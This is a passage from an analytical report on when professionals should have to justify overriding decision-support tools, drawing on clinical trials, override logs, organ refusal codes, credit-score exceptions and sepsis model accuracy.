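| List of alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The last column is a difference-in-differences estimate. Prescribing fell by 18.0 percentage points in practices with the justification prompt and by 11.0 points in the control group. The researchers assume that practices with the prompt would have had the same 11.0-point fall without it, so they attribute the remaining 7.0 points to the prompt. Without the control group, the prompt's effect would seem more than twice as large. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.1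 points for the effect.

The control group may have improved because its doctors had also taken an online course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were studying how they treated these infections. An earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, suggests that such influences can be large. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all participants within a year, and the fall was not significantly linked to any of the three measures. The systematic review gives an odds ratio of 0.98 for the pilot, which means almost no effect, but the confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 2.29, so the pilot was too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect.

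*Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Northwestern University Feinberg School of Medicine, 2017) credits the two successful measures, the justification prompt and the peer comparison, with preventing one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients. That matches their effects added together (12.2 percentage points). The justification prompt alone prevented about one for every 14 patients.

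Comparing doctors with their peers worked nearly as well as making them write a reason, and the confidence intervals are too wide to show that either was better. So the trial is good evidence that requiring an accountable justification can reduce a bad habit, but not that it is the only way to do so.

The main danger was that a doctor would withhold an antibiotic from someone who needed it. Meeker and colleagues therefore counted patients who went home without an antibiotic and came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was about 0.4% of visits in the control group. It was significantly higher only in practices that had both the justification prompt and the peer comparison, at about 1.4%. The researchers compared many combinations, so one high rate could be chance, and a return visit is not necessarily a serious harm. But the higher rate is also what we would expect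 if the two measures together deterred a few prescriptions that patients needed.

### What happened when the prompts stopped

After the justification prompts stopped, the practices that had used them lost most of their advantage over the control group, which suggests that writing reasons had not taught doctors to think differently about antibiotics. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the practices for another 12 months. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had used the prompt and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group, so the gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6. (The starting figures differ slightly from those at the end of the trial because the researchers fitted a new statistical model.)

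In practices that had received the peer comparison, prescribing rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed significantly below the control group's rate. The researchers suggest that doctors who received the emails had come to see careful prescribing as part of being a good doctor, while the justification prompt worked only while it kept appearing.

That explanation is a guess, but the figures suggest that the prompt acted mostly as a reminder or an obstacle. Linder concluded that clinics might keep such measures permanently, since they are cheap. The trial doesn't show whether the prompt would still work after five years, when doctors might be used to it and type whatever closes the box fastest.

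### Unnecessary tests in older patients

Some of the same researchers later tried a similar prompt on other kinds of unnecessary care. Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, randomised 60 practices in the Chicago area, with 371 clinicians, to education alone or education plus alerts for 18 months. The alerts covered three practices that specialists in the care of older people advise against:

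- PSA tests, which are blood tests for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 and over who had never had the disease
- urine tests in women aged 65 and over with no specific reason for one
- drug treatment that pushes blood sugar too low in people with diabetes aged 75 and over

All the alerts warned of harm to the patient. Some also described what colleagues did, for example that most of the health system's primary care doctors rarely or never used the PSA test in men over 75. Clinicians who ordered a PSA or urine test despite the alert also had to write a reason, which appeared in the patient's record under the heading "Testing Justification". If they wrote nothing, the software entered "No justification given". The diabetes alert did not require a reason.

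| Rate per 100 eligible patients | With alerts | Education only | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine tests without a recorded reason | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Diabetes overtreatment | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

The effect was smallest for diabetes, where clinicians did not have to give a reason. Stopping a diabetes drug is a bigger decision than skipping a test, and the two kinds of alert appeared in different situations, so the comparison can't show whether requiring a reason caused the difference.

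The result for urine tests has another weakness. The researchers counted a test as unnecessary if the woman's record contained no symptom or other reason for it, so a doctor could improve her figures by ordering the same test and recording a symptom. Persell and colleagues acknowledge this. They also checked the total number of urinalyses, the most common kind of urine test, and found that it fell by only 1.0 per 100 women more than in the control group. Part of the improvement probably came from doctors recording more reasons rather than ordering fewer tests. The same could happen wherever an institution judges overrides by whether staff gave a reason.

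The trial also found a possible harm. HbA1c measures average blood sugar over the past few months, and a result above 9% means poor control. Among patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, the share who later went above 9% rose from 1.0% (5 of 499) to 2.8% (22 of 782) in practices with the alerts and fell from 2.5% (10 of 406) to 1.6% (11 of 668) in the others. After adjustment, the alerts increased poor control by 0.47 per 100 patients, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.20. Emergency visits for high blood sugar did not increase.

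This probably happened because the warning about overtreatment led some doctors to cut treatment too far. The reason requirement can't have caused it directly, because the diabetes alert didn't include one. The result still matters for reason requirements, because any prompt that pushes doctors away from one error can push some of them into the opposite one.

The trial cannot separate the effect of giving a reason from the effects of warning about harm and describing what colleagues do. Persell and colleagues mention a trial by Ho and others in which similar alerts that only stated the recommendations did not significantly reduce unnecessary care. That would suggest the added elements help. But a simple recommendation against PSA testing did reduce testing among older men at the Veterans Affairs health system in Los Angeles, although that study did not randomly assign doctors.

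The researchers followed the practices for another year after switching off the alerts. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), PSA testing rose again among clinicians who had received the alerts. The difference in diabetes treatment disappeared, but the improvement in urine testing lasted. Perhaps doctors had got into the habit of ordering fewer tests, or of recording a symptom when they ordered one. The researchers recommend keeping such alerts in place, or showing them less often so that doctors don't tire of them.

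### Prompts that ask for no reason

A recent trial shows that doctors may change their decisions without having to give a reason. *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults*, published in JAMA in 2026, covered 201 primary care doctors in Massachusetts whose patients were aged 65 or over and took sleeping pills, sedatives or certain other drugs that are risky at that age. One group of doctors received a message at the patient's first visit suggesting that they discuss stopping the drug, and a second message at the next visit encouraging them to stop it. Another group received a message at the first visit and a reminder four weeks later.

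Doctors stopped or began to reduce at least one of the drugs for 36.8% of patients in the first group and 34.3% in the second, compared with 26.8% for doctors who received no messages. *Impact of behavioral science-based electronic health record tools on deprescribing* (Lauffenburger, 2026) also describes an earlier trial by the same team that compared 15 versions of these alerts with usual care. That trial directly tested seven principles from behavioural science, such as simpler wording and follow-up reminders, but did not include having to justify a decision among them.

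These trials therefore provide no direct evidence about reason requirements. But messages alone produced an increase of 6.5 to 10.4 percentage points, so an institution could try a well-timed reminder before requiring written explanations. The drugs and patients differ too much from those in the antibiotic trial to tell which method works better.

### When overriding requires a phone call

The prescribing alert that Brian Strom and his colleagues tested in Philadelphia was much harder to override than any of these. A doctor who saw it could not continue without calling the pharmacy, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. The alert appeared when a doctor ordered warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make patients on warfarin bleed. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few drug interactions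 "that have been shown to matter".

The trial randomised nearly 2,000 clinicians. Those who got the strict alert dropped the order in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) under the hospital's usual system. But four patients, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin, were treated late, by up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine says that none of the four came to harm, which is hard to reconcile with Strom's remark that the alert hurt people.

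The same ethics board had first rejected the trial because it thought the alert would obviously work and that it would be wrong to leave any patients without it. The alert did stop orders, as the board expected. But Strom and his colleagues counted an order as stopped if the doctor did not enter it again within 10 minutes, so they also counted it as a success when a doctor wrongly gave up on a drug the patient needed. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, such as having HIV.

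If doctors who saw the strict alert had given up orders at the usual rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194. The alert stopped roughly 85 more than that, and four patients are known to have received treatment late, or about one for every 21 additional orders stopped. Most patients who take both drugs don't bleed seriously, so it's unclear whether the alert prevented enough serious bleeding to justify the delays. A pharmacist's call could also have prevented some of the same injuries with less risk of delay.

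The same team also tested a gentler design, which had the opposite problem. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert about prescribing warfarin with NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen and also raises the risk of bleeding. Doctors had to respond to the alert before continuing, while the control group saw an ordinary warning. Having to respond did not reduce prescribing of the two drugs together any more than the ordinary warning did. Requiring a response may achieve little if people can give one without effort and no colleague will notice what they chose.

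### Which kinds of accountability make people think

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed decades of psychology experiments on what happens when people expect to have to explain themselves. They concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain a decision. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if they believe the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is interested in how they decided as well as in the outcome.

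People who have to justify a decision tend to adopt their audience's view without much thought if they know what it is. If they have already committed to a choice, they tend to look for arguments to defend it. An override prompt can easily produce either reaction, because the recommendation shows professionals what the institution prefers, and the prompt usually appears after they have decided to decline it.

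The antibiotic prompt had both features, since it appeared after the doctor had ordered the drug and told her what the guideline recommended. Based on Lerner and Tetlock's review, we would expect many doctors to simply conform. Conforming did no harm in most cases because the guideline was right. If a model had wrongly recommended against an antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia, the same pressure to conform could have been dangerous.

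More thought does not always help either. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which accountable people paid attention to more information, including irrelevant information, and so made worse predictions. A judge who has to explain why she is detaining a defendant might pay more attention to his out-of-state address because it sounds like a reason, although Angelova and colleagues found that an out-of-state address did not predict misconduct well.

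The kind of reason requested may also matter. In laboratory experiments, people answered two-choice questions and said how sure they were. Their confidence matched their accuracy better if they had first written down a reason their answer might be wrong, but writing down a reason in its favour did not help. Override prompts normally ask for reasons in favour of the override, which may leave an overconfident doctor just as confident. A hospital could instead ask for the strongest evidence that the tool is right, although the trials above did not test that.

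An institution that wants staff to think carefully could tell them in advance that a knowledgeable colleague will judge how they reached some of their decisions, including decisions to follow the tool. It could also have staff record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. These measures would be much closer to the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock's review than a box that opens after someone clicks "override". But they would take reviewers' time and may not suit alerts that appear many times a day.

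### When the recommendation may be wrong

The main weakness of the clinical trials as evidence about overriding a model is that the researchers knew in advance which choice they wanted doctors to make. They tested prompts meant to discourage practices that guidelines already advised against, and they mostly counted how often doctors stopped. A model's recommendation is sometimes wrong, so in a trial that measured only compliance, a prompt that led professionals to accept a wrong recommendation would count as a success.

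Suppose professionals are about to override 100 recommendations, and 60 of these overrides would be right and 40 wrong. If having to give a reason deters 30% of the wrong overrides and 10% of the right ones, it prevents 12 errors and causes 6, a net reduction of 6. The professionals still make 82 overrides and have to explain each one. If each explanation takes a minute, the requirement takes about 14 minutes of staff time for each net error avoided.

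Whether patients benefit depends on how serious each kind of error is. As before, B is the benefit of a correct override and L is the loss from a wrong one. The rule spares patients 12L in losses but deprives them of 6B in benefits, so it breaks even when B is twice L. If failing to override bad advice does three times as much harm as overriding good advice, the rule makes patients worse off even though it reduces the number of errors.

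More generally, let q be the share of intended overrides that are right, w the share of wrong overrides that the rule deters, and r the share of right ones that it deters. Leaving aside the time it takes, the rule helps if

(1 − q) × w × L > q × r × B.

The table gives invented cases. The last column shows how high the ratio of the benefit B to L can be before the rule does more harm than good.

| Overrides that are right | Wrong ones deterred | Right ones deterred | Errors prevented per 100 | Errors caused per 100 | Break-even B/L |
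|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 75% | 30% | 10% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 30% | 20% | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 8 | 12 | 0.67 |
| 35% | 20% | 20% | 13 | 7 | 1.86 |

When both errors are equally serious, a rule that deters wrong overrides three times as strongly as right ones helps only if fewer than 75% of overrides are right. For a form that deters both equally, the threshold is 50%. The break-even point depends on the ratio of w to r. A rule that deterred 3% of wrong overrides and 1% of right ones would break even at the same point as the rule in the first row, but it would prevent far fewer errors for almost the same amount of typing.

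Some studies of override quality give a value for q. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatologists were right in about a third of their refusals. Even a form that deterred good and bad refusals equally would have helped there, unless following a wrong answer was about twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. But most overrides of drug allergy alerts are appropriate. If 95% are right and both errors are equally serious, a reason requirement would have to deter wrong overrides 19 times as strongly as right ones to break even. Because missing a real allergy can kill, the actual figure is lower.

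The trials provide almost no information about w and r. In the antibiotic trial, nearly all the prescriptions that triggered the prompt were presumably wrong, so q was close to zero and the prompt would have helped even if it deterred good and bad prescriptions equally. The extra return visits in one group suggest that r was above zero, but not how large it was. Goodwin's experiment is more informative, because accuracy improved even though the statistical forecasts were sometimes worth changing. The gain from the bad changes that people dropped or improved must therefore have outweighed the loss from any good ones they gave up.

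To measure w and r for a trained model, researchers could use the same design as the dermatology study. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would have to write a reason whenever they declined the model's answer, and the others would not. The researchers would then count separately how many right and wrong refusals the requirement prevented. A further group would only have to click a second time, to test whether writing a reason has any effect beyond that of an extra step. Goodwin's results leave that in doubt.

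## What is a written record good for, and can its benefits be had without requiring reasons?

Even if writing a reason doesn't improve a decision, other people may need the record later. Someone who is denied a loan may want to know why. A regulator may want to check whether loan officers make exceptions more readily for white applicants than for black ones. The people who maintain the tool may want to find out where it goes wrong.

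These uses need different records. To explain an outcome, an institution needs a truthful account of one case, and usually only if the outcome hurt somebody. To detect discrimination, it needs records on everyone who could have received an exception, including those who didn't. To repair a tool, anonymous, incomplete reports can be enough. If 20 doctors report that an alert keeps counting drugs that patients have stopped taking, the developer can fix the fault even if 200 others wrote nothing.

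### Four million overrides in Riyadh

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 31 months of prescribing alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors overrode 4,231,743 of 4,446,730 alerts, or 95.2%. To override an alert, they had to pick a reason from a menu, and a free-text box then appeared.

Doctors chose the menu option "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.4%, they chose "physician approved override", which records only that a physician overrode the alert. The menu was part of the problem, because doctors could use it to record who had approved the order or that someone had reviewed the matter, but none of its options named a fact about the patient or a fault in the alert.

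Some of the more specific answers can't be right. Doctors chose "physician reviewed drug interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 interaction alerts, so they must have given that answer to at least 19,510 alerts about something else.

The free text was no better. Alsaidan and colleagues count 13,461 entries, and describe 9,158 as meaningless (such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh") and 4,376 as meaningful. Those two figures add up to 73 more than the total, but about two-thirds of the entries were meaningless either way. Doctors wrote something meaningful for roughly one override in 970. A meaningful entry could be as brief as "allowed by doctor", but in another, a doctor explained that a patient was struggling with refills that fell due on different days and had therefore received all the prescriptions at once.

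A patient who asked why a doctor had dismissed a warning would have learned almost nothing from this record, and it would have been little help in fixing the alerts. Counts of the alerts were more useful, since nearly 80% of them warned of a duplicate drug. A doctor prescribing 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate warnings. Someone could find that fault by checking which drugs triggered the most alerts, without any reasons from doctors.

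Two pharmacists also checked patients' records for 307 of the overrides and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The sample was spread across the types of alert, so rare types counted for far more than they do in practice. Weighting each type by its actual number of overrides raises the share to about 87%, although that figure depends mainly on 37 duplicate-drug alerts. The pharmacists also found a problem that the recorded reasons had not revealed, judging only 16 of 37 overrides appropriate when the alert concerned a newly recorded drug allergy.

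### Better reasons from Chicago

*A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* covers three pilot studies in Chicago primary care clinics in 2019. The alerts concerned opioids and, for older patients, risky drug combinations and unnecessary tests. As in the antibiotic trial, physicians could either type a reason, which colleagues would see, or leave the box blank.

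Physicians typed 560 reasons (the breakdown by study adds up to 562), in about 64% of the cases where they could have. The reasons averaged 29 characters, slightly longer than "has tried 4 other therapies". Most named a diagnosis or symptom, described the patient's history or treatment, or mentioned a discussion with the patient.

Several things probably made these reasons more informative than the ones from Riyadh. There was no menu, so physicians had to write their own reasons, and leaving the box empty would have looked bad to colleagues. The alerts also concerned only a few specific decisions. Fifty physicians wrote 560 reasons over 11 months, about one a month each, whereas the Saudi hospitals' software produced more than three alerts for every drug doctors ordered for an inpatient. The Chicago clinics had also volunteered. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered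 most.

Physicians did not always write something, even when colleagues could see the record. They gave a reason for 76% of the opioid alerts but only 21% of the alerts about unnecessary tests.

Three physicians then rated how appropriate each reason was and classed 65% as "uncertain". They saw only the typed reasons, not the rest of the record, so their ratings are little evidence of the quality of the decisions. The ratings do show that a short reason may be useless to an outsider, since one like "Benefits outweigh risk" could apply to any patient who receives any drug.

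The reasons were more useful for correcting the alerts. Some physicians mentioned a history of prostate cancer or a urinary symptom that would have prevented the alert if it had been on the patient's list of diagnoses. A programmer who reads such comments can make the alert check other parts of the record. The study recommends reading the comments especially when an alert is new. It also notes that the comments give no information about alerts that should have appeared and didn't. Similarly, override reasons give no direct information about bad advice that professionals followed.

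The study also suggests that patterns in these reasons could measure individual physicians' performance. That could make the reasons less reliable for other purposes. A physician who knows that a manager will score her reasons has an incentive to write whatever scores well rather than admit that she ignored an alert because it appeared at a bad moment. In the larger Chicago trial that followed one of these pilots, part of the apparent fall in unnecessary urine tests probably came from doctors recording more symptoms.

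### Why transplant centres refuse organs

When an organ becomes available in the United States, software ranks the waiting patients, and their transplant centres receive offers in that order. A surgeon who refuses an offer is in a similar position to a doctor who overrides a tool, although an offer isn't quite a recommendation, because the ranking determines whom to ask first, not whether the organ suits the patient. American centres have long had to give reasons for refusing offers.

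According to *Update to Refusal Codes* (Konigsburg, 2021), the rule comes from a federal regulation and a policy of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the system. The centre must choose a main reason from a list and may add a second. In the year to June 2020, 66% of the main reasons were "donor age or quality", while 21 of the 28 codes on the list together accounted for 5%. Transplant staff complained that the list was vague and out of date. The OPTN consulted them and replaced the list in December 2021.

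*24-Month Post-Implementation Monitoring Report Update to Refusal Codes* (Zehner, 2024) compares roughly two years before the change with two years after it. Before the change, centres gave "donor age or quality" for 67.2% of kidney refusals and 67.5% of liver refusals, so refusals of the two organs looked alike. The table shows some of the reasons centres gave afterwards.

| Reason under the new list | Kidney refusals | Liver refusals |
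|---|---|---|
| Organ would go too long without blood while chilled | 21.4% | 10.8% |
| Unacceptable test results | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Donor's medical history | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| Unacceptable biopsy results | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| Donor's age | 4.7% | 20.4% |
| Other | 7.6% | 10.3% |

The old code hid a large difference, because age is the most common reason for refusing a liver but a fairly minor one for refusing a kidney. A better list can therefore produce much better data from the same duty, without more typing for most refusals. However, Konigsburg estimated that the computer changes alone would take 1,665 hours. Use of "Other" has also grown, from 4.3% to 7.6% for kidneys and from 4.2% to 10.3% for livers, so the new list still doesn't cover everything.

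Even good codes do not show whether a refusal was right. The most common reason for refusing a kidney is that it would spend too long on ice, but part of that time may have passed while other centres considered and refused it. Zehner's figures also leave out organs that nobody accepted, where a mistaken refusal does the most harm.

Codes can also help reviewers find unusual decisions. Organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to transplant centres, must normally follow the ranking. According to the Alliance, an organ donation group, specific codes for bypassing patients identify organs allocated out of sequence. An auditor can use these codes to find the cases, but needs more information to judge whether an exception was justified.

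### Exceptions to a credit score

American lenders keep records of overrides partly to guard against discrimination. If a lender sets a minimum credit score, a loan officer can still approve someone who scores below it (a low-side override) or refuse someone who scores above it (a high-side override). In 2009 the federal banking agencies told their examiners to treat frequent overrides, unclear guidance on when to make them, and missing reasons in loan files as warning signs of discrimination.

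Recorded reasons can help show whether a racial gap in overrides has an explanation. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 black applicants fall just below the cut-off. The lender approves 120 of the white applicants and 60 of the black ones, and always records as its reason that the applicant is a long-standing customer. If 400 of the white applicants and 200 of the black ones are long-standing customers, the lender has approved 30% of such customers in each group, and the reason accounts for the gap. If each group has 400 long-standing customers, the lender has approved 30% of the white ones but only 15% of the black ones, and the stated reason can't explain the difference.

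The reasons alone would not have revealed this. The examiner also has to know how many long-standing customers received no exception, and those people do not appear in any record of overrides. The lender therefore needs data on all its applicants, including their race. American lenders must ask about race for mortgages but generally may not ask for other consumer loans, where analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses.

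In the first version of the example, black applicants may still have a complaint. A preference for long-standing customers could put them at a disadvantage without a good business reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. Federal regulators now pay much less attention to such complaints. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the concept from Regulation B, the main federal rule on discrimination in lending. But treating similar applicants differently because of their race remains illegal, and override records are most useful for detecting that.

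Regulation B also entitles rejected applicants to an explanation. The lender must either state its main reasons or tell the applicant that he has 60 days to ask for them. It can't say only that he failed to reach the required score. If he reached it and a loan officer turned him down anyway, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. The lender doesn't have to explain approvals, so the notices don't cover low-side overrides, in which an officer approves someone who scored too low. Those are the obvious place to look for favouritism, and an examiner has to find them in the lender's own files.

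### What a high override rate means

An override rate is cheap to produce, but the same rate can have very different causes. Let b be the share of a tool's recommendations that are bad, h the share of the bad ones that staff decline, and f the share of the good ones that they decline. Then

override rate = b × h + (1 − b) × f.

In each of these invented cases, staff override 30% of recommendations. The institution knows that rate but none of the three quantities on the right.

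| | Bad advice (b) | Bad advice declined (h) | Good advice declined (f) | Overrides that are right | Errors per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre tool, careful staff | 25% | 90% | 10% | 75% | 10 |
| Good tool, staff who decline at random | 5% | 30% | 30% | 5% | 32 |
| Bad tool, staff who miss half of its mistakes | 50% | 50% | 10% | 83% | 30 |

In the first case, the institution should mostly leave its staff alone. In the second, it would do better if they overrode the tool less often. In the third, it should repair or replace the tool, and staff should override it more often until then. Setting a 20% target for all three would improve only the second case, if any.

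The Saudi figures show that the override rate can badly mislead someone looking for careless doctors. Doctors overrode 94.7% of duplicate-drug alerts, and the pharmacists judged 86.5% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. Doctors overrode only 49.3% of alerts about newly recorded allergies, but most of the sampled overrides were inappropriate.

Bad timing can also raise the rate, even if the advice is good and the doctor intends to follow it. Doctors who saw the kidney disease alert in Boston often placed the recommended order outside the alert box. A log that ended when the doctor closed the box would count these cases as refusals.

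A low override rate is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the tool is good, that staff have stopped checking it, or that they are afraid to override it, as staff at naviHealth may have been.

Outcomes would help separate these explanations, but an institution often sees them for only one of the two options. A lender finds out whether an applicant it approved against the score repays, but not whether one it refused despite a good score would have repaid. If it judges its loan officers by defaults alone, it will notice their rash approvals but miss their unnecessary refusals. Angelova and colleagues faced the same problem with detained defendants.

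Organ refusals are a partial exception. When one centre refuses a kidney and another transplants it, doctors can see how well it works. But the kidney is in a different patient and has usually spent longer on ice, so its failure wouldn't prove the first centre was right to refuse it.

### Six alternatives to a compulsory reason

An institution could get some of the benefits of a written record without making everyone explain every override.

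| Alternative | Explains an outcome | Detects unfair exceptions | Finds faults in the tool | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic log | No | Yes, if linked to data on race, sex and so on | Shows where to look | Why people declined |
| Optional comments | Rarely | No | Often | The views of those who don't write |
| Review of a random sample | Only in the sampled cases | Only large differences | Yes, if they are common | Rare faults |
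| Reasons on request | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Fresh memories, and people who don't know to ask |
| Reasons when the decision harms someone | Yes | Only among refusals | Partly | Favourable exceptions |
| Aggregate data without names | No | Only across the institution | Yes | Patterns in one person's decisions |

A good automatic log records both the recommendations people followed and those they declined, what the tool displayed, and which version was running. A hospital can then see, for example, that doctors decline a dose recommendation for 90% of patients with weak kidneys but only 20% of other patients. The hospital still has to find out why, but it can ask five doctors instead of making all of them write a reason every time. The main risk is that a manager uses the log to punish people for overriding.

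Optional comments can supply much of what a log lacks. The Chicago study cites earlier work by Joglekar and others, in which giving a reason was optional and colleagues couldn't see it. The study agrees with that work's conclusion that reading comments after an alert goes live helps reduce needless alerts. The comments can't show how common a problem is, since three complaints may come from one irritated doctor. That matters less to someone repairing a tool than whether the complaint is correct, which they can check in the log.

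Reviewing a sample takes more effort per case but may take far less in total. If each of the Saudi pharmacists spent 20 minutes (an invented figure) on each of the 307 overrides, their review took about 205 hours in total. If doctors took five seconds to pick each reason from the menu, they spent almost 5,900 hours doing so. The pharmacists' review was also much more informative.

The results of a review depend on the reviewers' criteria. In an earlier pilot, while they were still developing their criteria, Alsaidan and colleagues judged only 54 of 92 randomly chosen alerts (59%) to be appropriately overridden. A small sample will also miss most rare faults. If a fault affects one override in 1,000, a random sample of 307 has about a 26% chance of including an example. Sampling more heavily from the dangerous types of alert makes it easier to find faults there. The sample should also include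 recommendations that people followed, because reviewers who see only overrides can't find cases where someone followed a recommendation they should have overridden.

Requiring reasons only on request may save less time than it seems to. Regulation B allows lenders to give reasons only when an applicant asks, but they must then give the real ones, so a lender will probably want its staff to note them at the time. Such a rule also doesn't help people who don't realise there is anything to ask about. Patients, for example, rarely know when a doctor has dismissed an alert.

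Requiring reasons when a decision harms someone solves that problem, because the person affected receives the explanation or at least learns that they can get one. As with insurance denials in California, the duty doesn't depend on whether the professional agreed with the software. It works well when it's clear which decision is harmful, such as refusing a loan or a benefit. It is much harder to apply to a choice between two drugs when either could turn out to be harmful.

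Aggregate data protect staff from retaliation, but they can conceal one person's discrimination. Suppose 20 loan officers handle equal numbers of similar applicants from two groups. Nineteen of them make exceptions for 20% of each group, while the last makes exceptions for 40% of one group and none of the other. The overall rates are 21% and 19%, a difference that would hardly attract attention. In a small department, removing names may not protect staff, because colleagues can work out who made a decision from details such as a night shift.

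The lender could replace each name with a code and let only someone outside the line of management match codes to names. An auditor could then notice the one officer with the strange pattern, but her manager could not browse everyone's overrides. The proposed federal ban on sharing identifiable override data would still need to allow this, because a code that can be traced to a person may count as identifiable.

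A log, optional comments and an occasional review together seem better for finding faults in a tool than compulsory reasons of the Saudi kind, and they take staff less time. The case for compulsory reasons is stronger when staff can grant a valuable exception to some people and not to others. A log can show that one group receives fewer exceptions, but a reviewer needs the stated reasons to test whether staff applied the same standard to both groups.

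### The feedback function in American health software

Most American hospitals already have software that can collect some of these data. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the federal programme that certifies electronic health record systems. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the programme as voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians said they had certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

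One certification criterion, described in *Decision support interventions* (2024), requires software to let users give electronic feedback on decision support and to let certain staff export it in a computer-readable form. The exported record must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. Nobody has to write anything, so the criterion requires only an event log with optional comments. The log does identify the user, which matters to anyone worried about retaliation.

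ONC kept this requirement when it made large cuts to its certification rules. It published the new rule on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule keeps the feedback function under a new paragraph number. The original proposal would also have removed the criteria for tamper-resistant logs and audit reports, which ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists, but ONC kept them.

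The feedback requirement covers only what the rule calls evidence-based interventions, such as alerts that apply a published guideline, and this leaves a large gap. It would cover the kidney disease alert in Boston but not a trained model that predicts sepsis. Under the new rule, certified software also no longer has to support information about how developers trained and tested a predictive tool, and developers no longer have to analyse and reduce the risks of the predictive tools they supply.

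Hospitals may therefore know less about a trained model when they buy it, and have no guarantee that their software will record how clinicians respond to it. Legal 500 expects that many of the capabilities ONC has dropped will depend on contracts. A hospital that buys such a model could use the contract to require the same exportable record that certified software must provide for simple alerts, plus the model's version and output.

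## When have tools been switched off for one condition, patient group or place?

When a tool keeps failing on one kind of patient, a hospital can let doctors override its advice each time or suspend the tool for all of those patients. Well-documented suspensions are rare. In the clearest example, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off a sepsis alert because nurses complained about it. In other cases, authorities have changed part of a tool or kept it running despite objections.

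### Why a tool can work on average and fail in one place

A model learns which signs went together with a disease in one set of patients, and it is less accurate where those signs mean something else. For example, infection raises the white blood cell count, but so do steroids. A sepsis model that relies on that count will raise more false alarms on a ward where most patients take steroids. A model can also become less accurate if a hospital's machines give slightly different readings from those in its training data.

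Record-keeping also differs between hospitals. The health records company Epic trained its Epic Sepsis Model to recognise sepsis from billing codes, according to MedCity News (2021). Billing practices vary, so the same code may not identify the same patients everywhere. The model also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, which depends on how quickly staff notice it.

Even if none of this differs, a tool can become much less useful where the disease is rarer. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease for whom the alert appears, and specificity is the share of people without it for whom it does not. If the sensitivity is s, the specificity is t and a proportion p of patients have the disease, then

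share of alerts that are correct = s × p / (s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)).

In the invented cases below, the sensitivity is always 80% and the specificity always 90%.

| Patients with the disease, per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

A doctor in the first hospital should take every alert seriously. In the last hospital, 99 of every 107 alerts are false, so a doctor who overrides nearly all of them may be using good judgment. A single override rate for both hospitals would hide this difference.

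Even without such a fall, most of the Epic model's alerts were false. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each correct alert. If sepsis were half as common and the model otherwise performed the same, there would be about 15 false alarms for each correct alert.

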